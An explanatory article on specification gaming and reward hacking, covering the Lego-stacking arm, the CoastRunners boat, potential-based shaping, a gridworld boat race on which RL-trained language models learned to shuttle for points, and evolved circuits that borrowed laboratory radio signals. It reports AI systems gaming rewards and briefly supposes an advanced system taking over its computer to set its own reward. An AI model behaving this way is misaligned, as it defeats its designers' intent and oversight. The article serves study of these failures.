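# Specification Gaming: Documented Cases in AI, Engineering and Human Institutions

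## What specification gaming is and how cases have been collected

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the person who set it wanted. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research, where programs given a score to increase sometimes do so in ways the researchers did not intend. People do it too, as when a student whose teacher rewards correct homework copies a classmate's answers. Economists and social scientists described the pattern in human institutions decades before AI researchers named it.

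Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, describe work at the AI laboratory DeepMind to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for steps along the way. In the published version, the arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1.0 for stacking it. At some stage of the design, though, they had calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that made the case well known, gives that point as the bottom face of a red block that the arm should have put on a blue one.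 The arm learned to earn the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of stacking it on the blue block.

The stack was the intended goal, and the flip was the exploit. The height of the bottom face was the proxy, the measurable quantity rewarded in place of the goal. The learning algorithm was the optimiser, a term for anything that searches for a higher score, including a person or an organisation.

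Popov and colleagues mention the flip in part of one sentence, in a list of failures they encountered while designing the reward, and show it in a video. The retelling simplifies slightly by presenting the height of the face as the reward for the whole task. In the original, it was used only in the intermediate reward for grasping. The repair worked, and the arms they finally trained stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards and reward only a finished stack if they began training episodes partway through a successful attempt.

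### How the two kinds of algorithm search

Many of the AI cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum has no term for what the designer intended. In another of the Lego failures, the arm lifted the brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Adding intermediate rewards, such as the one for grasping, is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. The best policy stays the same if the designer gives every situation a value and rewards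 the agent only for the (suitably discounted) change in value, so that going round in a loop earns nothing overall, but the Lego rewards did not have that form.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, copies them with random changes, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. The fitness function computes the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. To get a steady walk, an experimenter might measure how far each robot travels before it falls, and breed from the ones that went furthest. Distance is a proxy for walking steadily, so a robot that covers distance without walking can also score well. Some experiments have no fitness function. Digital organisms instead compete for memory or processor time, and the rules of their world determine which of them keep reproducing.

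### Where the borders are

Many AI researchers use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming, as does *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking is more useful as the narrower term, for systems trained or scored with a reward. A university that manipulates its ranking data, for example, is gaming a specification, but it isn't being trained with a reward signal.

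Researchers also distinguish two ways of getting an unearned score. In reward gaming, the agent exploits an objective that the designer got wrong. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the course. In reward tampering, the agent exploits the way the objective is implemented or stored, for example through a bug in the scoring code. Specification gaming in the broad sense includes both, and Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding tampering among the problems that a solution to specification gaming would have to address.

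Writers draw this border in different places. In the 2020 article, tampering means that the agent manipulates whatever physically holds its objective. For example, a very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value, or a traffic system meant to satisfy its users might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. One simulated walker exploited a physics bug to slide along the ground. The article treats this as a different kind of case, in which the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. Yet Victoria Krakovna, the article's first author, had earlier used "tampering" for an agent that triggered a bug in the arcade game Qbert and collected close to a million points.

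Dharna and colleagues divide the cases differently, into those that come from flawed reward signals and those that come from environments with too few constraints. They separate the two because the first kind needs a new reward, while the second needs bug fixes or rules that the designer had left unstated. They add that the categories overlap, since rewards and constraints together make up the task.

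The Lego block case is hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues read it as an incomplete specification, which should also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. But "the wrong reference point" could equally describe a slip by a programmer who knew which point to use, and the arm would have behaved the same way in either case.

Gaming is easier to tell apart from plain failure. An arm that drops the brick scores badly and also fails to do what the designer wanted, so it is just a weak solution. A bug that crashes the simulator or adds points at random is just a bug until a search finds behaviour that triggers it and scores higher as a result.

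Gaming is harder to separate from ingenuity, because the same search produces both. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that went against what professionals are taught, and it won the game. Go is a favourable case because the program is scored on winning, which is also what its makers want. Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to draw the line between ingenuity and gaming. They also point out that a researcher who is only testing whether an algorithm can raise a score has no reason to mind a loophole, and may take the exploit as a sign that the algorithm works well. Whether a solution counts as gaming therefore depends on somebody's purpose, and people can disagree about the label when that purpose was vague.

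Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a goal that matched the right one only during training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent always visited them in the correct order, and the first agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the first agent followed that one too, and kept following it while its own reward turned negative.

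One can usually distinguish the two faults by the score. The arm that flipped the block was collecting reward, whereas the agent that followed the wrong guide was losing it. But the distinction depends on how broadly one defines the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so one could say that the designers misspecified the sphere task by never including a bad guide. Defining the specification as only whatever assigns the score keeps the two faults separate and is more useful for sorting cases.

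### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement about proxies going wrong began as a joke about money by the British economist Charles Goodhart at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In the early 1970s several central banks had started to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely among the measures chosen as targets. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists two papers by Goodhart in its 1976 conference volumes, one on monetary relationships in general and one on British experience.

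In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the line a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He thinks it contains the core of a more formal argument by the economist Robert Lucas, that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the means of control. Short versions of the law leave out his further point that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, so they may adjust their own behaviour, or look away when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

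Steele (1999) argues in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities Goodhart warned about are more than coincidences in the data, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in place when the figures were collected. The Lego case fits this reading well. A block's bottom face is normally high off the table because something has lifted the block, and that stayed true until an algorithm searched for other ways to raise the face.

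Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. His examples included school tests and police crime figures. Goodhart's claim was about a regularity that stops being informative, while Campbell's also covers damage to the teaching or policing itself.

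Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in 1997 about audit and ratings in British universities. Her wording is handier than Goodhart's but much more sweeping. He described a tendency, and many targets still carry some information after people start working towards them.

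### Three collections of cases

AI researchers traded stories of specification gaming for years before anyone collected them systematically. Few were published because, according to Lehman and colleagues, an experimenter who finds that evolution has exploited a bug usually fixes the bug, reruns the experiment, and shares the story at conferences instead. Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

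Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising, a broader criterion than gaming. They sort them into four groups: fitness functions that failed to express what the experimenter wanted, bugs that evolution exposed, results better than anyone had expected, and digital solutions that resemble those in nature. Specification gaming belongs mainly to the first two groups, so the 32 is not a count of gaming cases.

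Krakovna's list, a public spreadsheet, has a narrower subject and looser sourcing. She compiled it in April 2018 from several existing lists, including those of the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and opened a form for anyone to submit more. It began with 30 examples. By April 2020 it had around 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues, and in AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she cites over 70 empirical examples. She accepts only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely surprising or poor, and does not require a scientific paper. An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, lists journal articles and conference papers as original sources, but also YouTube videos, a bug report and a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner.

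Krakovna has said that one use of the list is to persuade people. People who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, and she found that this reply was harder to defend when they were shown fifty examples.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, describes itself as a sequel to the 2018 collection, extended from evolution to machine learning in general. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and told by the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews, papers and other public accounts, some with further details from the people concerned. With one acknowledged exception, the collection covers only behaviour that turned up while researchers were after something else, and leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would blackmail, deceive or otherwise misbehave. That rule matters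 particularly for language models, because some of the most widely reported examples come from staged tests. Here too the anecdotes include successes, such as AlphaGo's move.

The three collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases more than once. At least a dozen entries in the copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet credit Lehman and colleagues. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both the 2018 and 2026 papers, and Krakovna co-wrote the 2026 one. All three collections are also biased towards striking cases, and none records how often an optimiser given a proxy did the intended task.

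## The racing boat that circled for points

The circling boat comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei first described the boat's behavior in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post for the AI laboratory OpenAI. OpenAI had recently started running experiments in Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and its researchers included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

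Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for making progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. This is a sensible assumption for human players, because someone trying to finish follows the route and hits targets on the way.

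The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing the circle so that it reached them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players. OpenAI did not publish the raw scores or the number of people who played, so it is hard to judge how good the human players were. OpenAI also reported that circling scored more than any boat could get by completing the course normally, which is a more useful comparison. Further training towards the same score would therefore not have rewarded the agent for switching to racing.

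Some details have changed in retelling. The targets in OpenAI's account became green blocks in the article by Krakovna and colleagues, pylons in the account by Dharna and colleagues, and powerups elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues also call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's account places it in Universe. These slips are harmless, but Krakovna and colleagues' description of the points as a shaping reward matters more. The Lego arm had a reward for stacking as well as its shaping rewards, whereas the points in CoastRunners were the game's own score, which the researchers used as the whole reward. Without the targets, the boat would have little or nothing to learn from.

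### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a boat finishes the course in 90 seconds, hits 30 targets worth 100 points each on the way, and gets a 1,000-point bonus at the finish line, for a total of 4,000 points. A second boat stays in the lagoon and hits three targets on each 6-second circle. In 90 seconds it completes 15 circles and earns 4,500 points, and it can keep circling after the first boat has finished.

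A designer who noticed the problem might make the targets reappear more slowly. If each circle took 7 seconds, the boat would complete only 12 circles in 90 seconds and earn 3,600 points, less than it would earn by racing. A finishing bonus of more than 1,500 points would also make racing score higher than circling.

However, both repairs rely on the game stopping after 90 seconds. If it instead lasts five minutes and the boat can start racing at any time, circling throughout earns 15,000 points. If the designer then doubles the bonus to 2,000, the best plan is to circle for three and a half minutes and then race to the line, which earns 10,500 + 5,000 = 15,500 points. Anyone who checked only whether the boat finished would think the repair had worked, even though the boat was finishing as late as possible. Slower targets have the same weakness, since the boat can still fill any spare time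 with circles, but allowing each target to score only once removes the loop.

Discounting makes finishing even less attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a 1,000-point bonus 90 seconds away counts for about 405 points at the start, while the boat can earn points in the lagoon almost at once.

So whether the boat races depends on the layout and timing of the game as much as on the points. Dharna and colleagues argue similarly that the agent in the real CoastRunners would probably not have learned to circle forever if the track had no lagoon or the targets were in slightly different places. They conclude that designers can't check a reward without also checking the environment.

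### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, which the Lego rewards lacked. The designer first chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. A state is a full description of the agent's situation, and a good potential is higher in states closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

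F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

The simplest case has no discounting, so γ is 1. In the invented boat race, the designer could set the potential at 40 points for each percent of the course the boat has covered. The boat then earns 200 points for sailing from 20 to 25 percent and loses them if it drifts back to 20. A boat that sails in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses cancel.

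With discounting, the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every other term in the middle. After n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

For a closed loop sₙ is the same state as s₀, so the total is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is zero when γ is 1. When γ is less than 1, the total for a single loop is slightly different from zero, but this doesn't help a circling agent. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and every policy ends up with the same total of −Φ(s₀) as long as the potential stays within fixed limits. Subtracting the same number from every policy's score leaves their ranking unchanged. (If the task has an end, the designer has to give the final states a potential of zero for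 the same argument to work.)

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless, but the designer has no general guarantee and needs to check the particular task.

The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Adding a shaping term to the CoastRunners score would therefore have left circling as the best policy. To fix the problem, OpenAI's researchers would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race and then use the potential to help the agent find the finish.

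The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which a real algorithm may never find. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the agent with particular estimates of how good each action is. A designer who chooses a poor potential therefore starts the agent with poor estimates. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that they made learning only marginally faster, although the results were much less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

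### The same loop in other tasks

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential. One was in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Part of every loop brought the bicycle closer to the goal, and the agent did not lose an equal amount of reward when it rode away again. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have imposed that loss. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they eventually solved the combined task of balancing and riding to the goal.

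Ng and colleagues also cite a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball as well as for scoring. It learned to keep touching the ball. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the rewards for touches can add up until they outweigh the reward for a goal. A designer who compares one touch with one goal won't notice this, because a goal can be worth far more than any single touch.

Agents have farmed renewable rewards in more complicated games too, for instance by letting enemies in StarCraft II regrow their shields, or by killing monsters near the entrance of the dungeon in NetHack. An agent trained on the video game Pokémon Red is a more surprising case, because its reward was meant to be given only for new things. Peter Whidden wanted the agent to explore, so his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had already seen and gave a reward only when a new screen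 had no close match among them. According to the account he gave to Dharna and colleagues, this worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Then it got stuck in the starting town, in an area with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept combining into screens that the program counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town.

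Whidden fixed this by raising the novelty threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a description of the scene, such as "flowers are present", instead of the individual pixels would not have fallen into this trap. They add that it might find another source of endless novelty in the descriptions.

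### How people write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that these mistakes don't come from carelessness or from the early days of the field. The researchers surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people trained in the field an hour to write a reward for a small simulated world and train an agent with it.

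The agent in this world moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct answer gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and nothing otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

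Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some versions of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. For example, one participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points each time, much like the boat in its lagoon, even though the reward's ranking of the four situations looks reasonable.

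Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked and found that 83% judged how good each situation was on its own, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Trial and error also led some participants to pass over better rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on at least the easy grids, 15 had earlier written one that did substantially better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

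The study used a single toy problem, and its experts were mostly PhD students, with some advanced undergraduates, so the percentages may not carry over to experienced engineers working on a product. It is good evidence of the kind of mistake people make, but much weaker evidence of how often they make it. On the other hand, real tasks involve choosing far more than four numbers, and designers often have no correct measure of success to compare their reward with.

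### A boat race on 25 squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem, built at DeepMind. The board is five squares by five, with walls around the edge and one in the middle, which leaves a ring of eight squares. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints a text version of the board in which four of these squares, one on each side of the ring, have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. It is supposed to complete laps as fast as possible. Leike and colleagues measured this with a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts anticlockwise movement from clockwise movement.

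A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. The agent can also step onto an arrow and back off repeatedly. Each pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so eight moves again earn 4 points. Both policies gain 2 points on one move, lose 1 on the next, and repeat, so their returns are equal even with discounting.

The loophole differs from the one in CoastRunners, where circling scored more than racing, because on the small board moving back and forth earns the same reward as completing laps. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to move back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the same behaviour from agents trained only on the visible reward, and the researchers had to train on the hidden score to get well-behaved agents for a different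 experiment.

Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the fault is that the reward is not potential-based. This explains why moving back and forth earns points, but a potential that depended only on the boat's position would not be enough to fix it, because a complete lap also ends where it started and so would earn nothing extra either. The designer would have to include the number of laps in the state or, more simply, subtract 3 points for stepping back over an arrow. Moving back and forth would then lose 2 points per pair of moves, while a lap would still earn 4.

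Leike and colleagues also address the objection that the test is unfair because the agent cannot know that moving back and forth is not an equally good answer. They accept that standard algorithms have no mechanism for solving the problem, but reply that rewards will often be wrong in practice, so researchers should look for agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They add that an agent can earn more reward by overcoming a difficulty such as a changed environment, but has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward.

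### Language models on the same board

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on the board in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026). They gave four models the grid as text and the available moves, but did not tell them the aim or how they would earn points. Each episode lasted 50 moves. They also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on the visible points.

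| Model | Visible points | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B) after training on visible points | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum number of visible points at about 50, but that figure is for the original 100 moves. In 50 moves, an agent can earn at most 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking therefore came close to a perfect score on both measures by completing laps.

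The results for the other untrained models are weaker evidence of gaming than the paper suggests. It describes Qwen3-235B-Instruct's behaviour as a clear exploit, but a model that had exploited the arrows would have earned points. Its score of −19.94 means it must have entered an arrow square correctly only about ten times in 50 moves, which is just poor play. GPT-5-mini is a more plausible case. In one episode it began moving between two squares after move 36, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. But it earned less than half of the available points overall and also made some progress around the track. Since it hadn't been given the scoring rules, it is hard to tell whether it was pursuing points or was confused.

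The trained models are much more convincing. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models did badly on both measures. Afterwards the two larger ones earned about 22 of the 25 possible points while making almost no net progress, and the smaller ones learned the same back-and-forth movement. (The largest model's training run ended early because of its cost.)

Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure of exploration, in which the models settle on the loop before they try a full lap. That may well be how it happened, but I don't think better exploration would have solved the problem, because a full lap earned exactly the same as the loop. Çağatan and Zhao report that larger models and a bonus for more varied outputs didn't help, as one would expect, because neither change made a lap earn more. They also tested finer-grained credit for individual moves, and prompts that encouraged exploration, but report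 those results for other gridworlds.

### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested in 2016 having agents learn from human demonstrations, human feedback, or experience with similar games. It did not report retraining the boat with any of these methods, so the CoastRunners case provides no direct evidence of which would have worked.

Demonstrations seem well suited to this case. Almost everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would try to finish too. But somebody has to be able to demonstrate the task. Pure imitation also doesn't train an agent to outperform its demonstrators, and people often use reinforcement learning because they want an agent that can.

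OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. This is plausible, because anyone who watched it for a minute would see the problem. Feedback is less reliable for tasks where a bad result can look like a good one. Human judges have approved a robot hand that only appeared to be grasping an object, for example. Leike and colleagues also warn that a learned reward can be slightly wrong in situations where people have given too little feedback, and that an agent can exploit those errors.

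The third proposal was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which would favour finishing because that is usually the goal of a race. OpenAI warned that an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, and then apply the same small penalty where leaving the road is dangerous. It also warned that a neural network used to infer the reward might give high rewards to situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

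Language models now offer a partial test of this idea, since their training data includes a great deal about games. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, which suggests that a model can sometimes infer the aim from the layout alone. The gridworlds have been public since 2017, so it may instead have recognised the board. Çağatan and Zhao left out descriptions of the task to make this less likely. But inferring the aim only helps if training rewards the model for acting on it. The Qwen2.5 models received points for moving back and forth, and learned to do so. They were smaller and started out much worse at the task, so their results don't show what the same training would do to Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

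Booth and colleagues think their results support another approach, inverse reward design, in which the program treats the reward a person has written as evidence of what they want and tries to infer the intended reward. This fits the behaviour of their participants, many of whom wrote rewards that worked for easy layouts but failed for harder ones. In a version that Leike and colleagues describe, the program asks a person when the intention is unclear. In the boat race, the program would still have to recognise the lagoon of reappearing targets as a reason to ask.

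## Evolved circuits that borrowed signals from the laboratory

In hardware evolution, which engineers at the University of Sussex pursued in the 1990s, an evolutionary algorithm sets up each candidate as a physical circuit and scores its measured behaviour. Anything that affects the measurement can affect the score, including other equipment in the room. The search can therefore exploit much more than the agents in CoastRunners and the gridworlds could, since they were limited to what programmers had put into a simulated world.

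Bird and Layzell describe the best-known result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). A search for circuits that generate a steady signal also produced circuits that picked up a signal from nearby computers.

### An oscillator without capacitors

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a fixed frequency, in this case 25 kHz (25,000 times a second). Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need a larger capacitor or resistor, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so engineers usually put them outside it, which adds some cost. Layzell gave the evolutionary search ten transistors and no capacitors.

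Layzell used a device he had designed, the evolvable motherboard. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes it as a grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches and sockets for plug-in components. A computer opens and closes the switches to connect the components in any combination, which Layzell estimated allows about 10⁴²⁰ circuits. The computer can set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second, so it can try a great many circuits.

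The search used a genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm. A string of digits described each circuit, and the algorithm made new strings by joining part of one parent to part of another. Layzell measured frequency with a converter that turned the output's frequency into a voltage, which the computer read. The voltage indicated how fast the output was oscillating, but not where the oscillation came from.

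### What the fitness function rewarded

A network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, and random wiring almost never produces them. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of real oscillation. The Lego arm had the same problem when only a finished stack earned reward. Layzell used a similar solution, rewarding the amplitude (size) of the output even if it was just noise, so that the search had somewhere to start.

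If a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency, the score was

fitness = a + k × (fmin / fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|)

when f was above 60 Hz, and simply a otherwise. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly 25 kHz, and it falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz. The ratio fmin/fmax compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it equals 1 for a perfectly constant signal and drops towards zero for an erratic one. The constant k converts frequency to volts. Layzell set it so that 25 kHz corresponded to 3 volts, which makes k equal to 0.00012 volts per hertz.

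The computer took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds. A 25 kHz signal completes 50 cycles in that time, which is enough to estimate its frequency but not to tell whether it will still be there a second later.

The following example uses invented signals, all with an average frequency of 25 kHz, and assumes that the formula counts amplitude in volts.

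| Signal | Amplitude | Lowest and highest frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real oscillator | 100 mV | 25 and 25 kHz | 0.10 + 3.00 = 3.10 |
| Received signal during a steady spell | 30 mV | 24.5 and 25.5 kHz | 0.03 + 2.88 = 2.91 |
| The same received signal when it fluctuates | 30 mV | 5 and 45 kHz | 0.03 + 0.33 = 0.36 |

During a steady period, the received signal scores about 94% as high as the real oscillator. Its low amplitude reduces its score very little, because nearly all of the score comes from the frequency term.

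Amplitude probably mattered much more early in the search. The converter responded only to signals larger than 10 millivolts, so a circuit with a weak output got no reward for its frequency. Rewarding amplitude favoured amplifiers, and once an amplifier had boosted a faint signal from the air to more than 10 millivolts, it could start to receive the frequency reward.

Layzell had anticipated that a circuit might borrow the hum of mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz in the UK and easily leaks into sensitive equipment. He set the 60 Hz limit to stop the search from rewarding that hum, but the limit did not exclude higher frequencies emitted by the laboratory's computers.

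### Ten oscillators and some radios

Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved in physical hardware to reach their target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, showed that their signals were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that those signals had stayed steady long enough to pass the 2-millisecond test. They don't say how many circuits did this.

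Short retellings can give the impression that the experiment produced a radio instead of an oscillator. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) mentions the real oscillators but describes them as "a few circuits" and the radio as a single one. Half of the runs succeeded, though, and Bird and Layzell describe more than one radio.

To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The search found both in the motherboard. The copper tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. An open switch is supposed to break the connection, but even at such a high resistance it let a tiny signal through. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues write "We achieved this" about the aerial, as if they had built it on purpose, but the same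 passage credits the evolutionary process with using the switches and circuit boards, which agrees with the earlier paper.

Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance with a test. When someone moved a hand close to one of these non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage rose. It stayed high while the hand was there and fell if the person was earthed. This is good evidence that the inputs were sensitive enough to receive radio signals, but weaker evidence that the signals came from the PCs. Bird and Layzell do not describe switching the PCs off to check. They write that it "seems" the circuits were amplifying radio signals, and people who retell the story tend to leave out that caution.

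Better tests would not have been hard to design. The real oscillators reached 100 millivolts and the radios no more than about 50, so a minimum amplitude would have separated them, at least until the search found a circuit with more amplification. The minimum would have worked better as a final check, because applying it from the start would have brought back the original problem of nothing scoring. Measuring each promising circuit again a few seconds later would have detected the fluctuating frequency more directly.

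Bird and Layzell do not report trying any such repair. They were interested in how new sensors evolve, and the radio was valuable for that research even though it had gamed its score as an oscillator. They presented it as only the second device to have built its own sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution. The first was made in 1958 by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who put electrodes into a dish of iron solution and let metal threads grow between them. Pask rewarded useful responses with more current, and in about half a day he had trained a dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

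They also argue that a simulation could not have produced it. The programmer of a simulation decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the PCs. Simulations have their own loopholes, but those come from how people wrote the software.

### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Layzell had seen a circuit use laboratory equipment in an earlier experiment. The task was to evolve a NOT gate, a logic circuit whose output is low when its input is high, and vice versa. He tested each candidate with 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. The score was the total output voltage for the low inputs minus the total for the high ones, so a perfect gate running on 2.8 volts would score about 140,000 millivolts.

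After more than 2,000 generations, the search found a gate that scored around 133,000. Current needs a complete path through a circuit, but this gate did not use the 0-volt line that Layzell had provided. Its path to 0 volts went through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. The circuit worked in a later simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a simple resistance, which confirmed the explanation.

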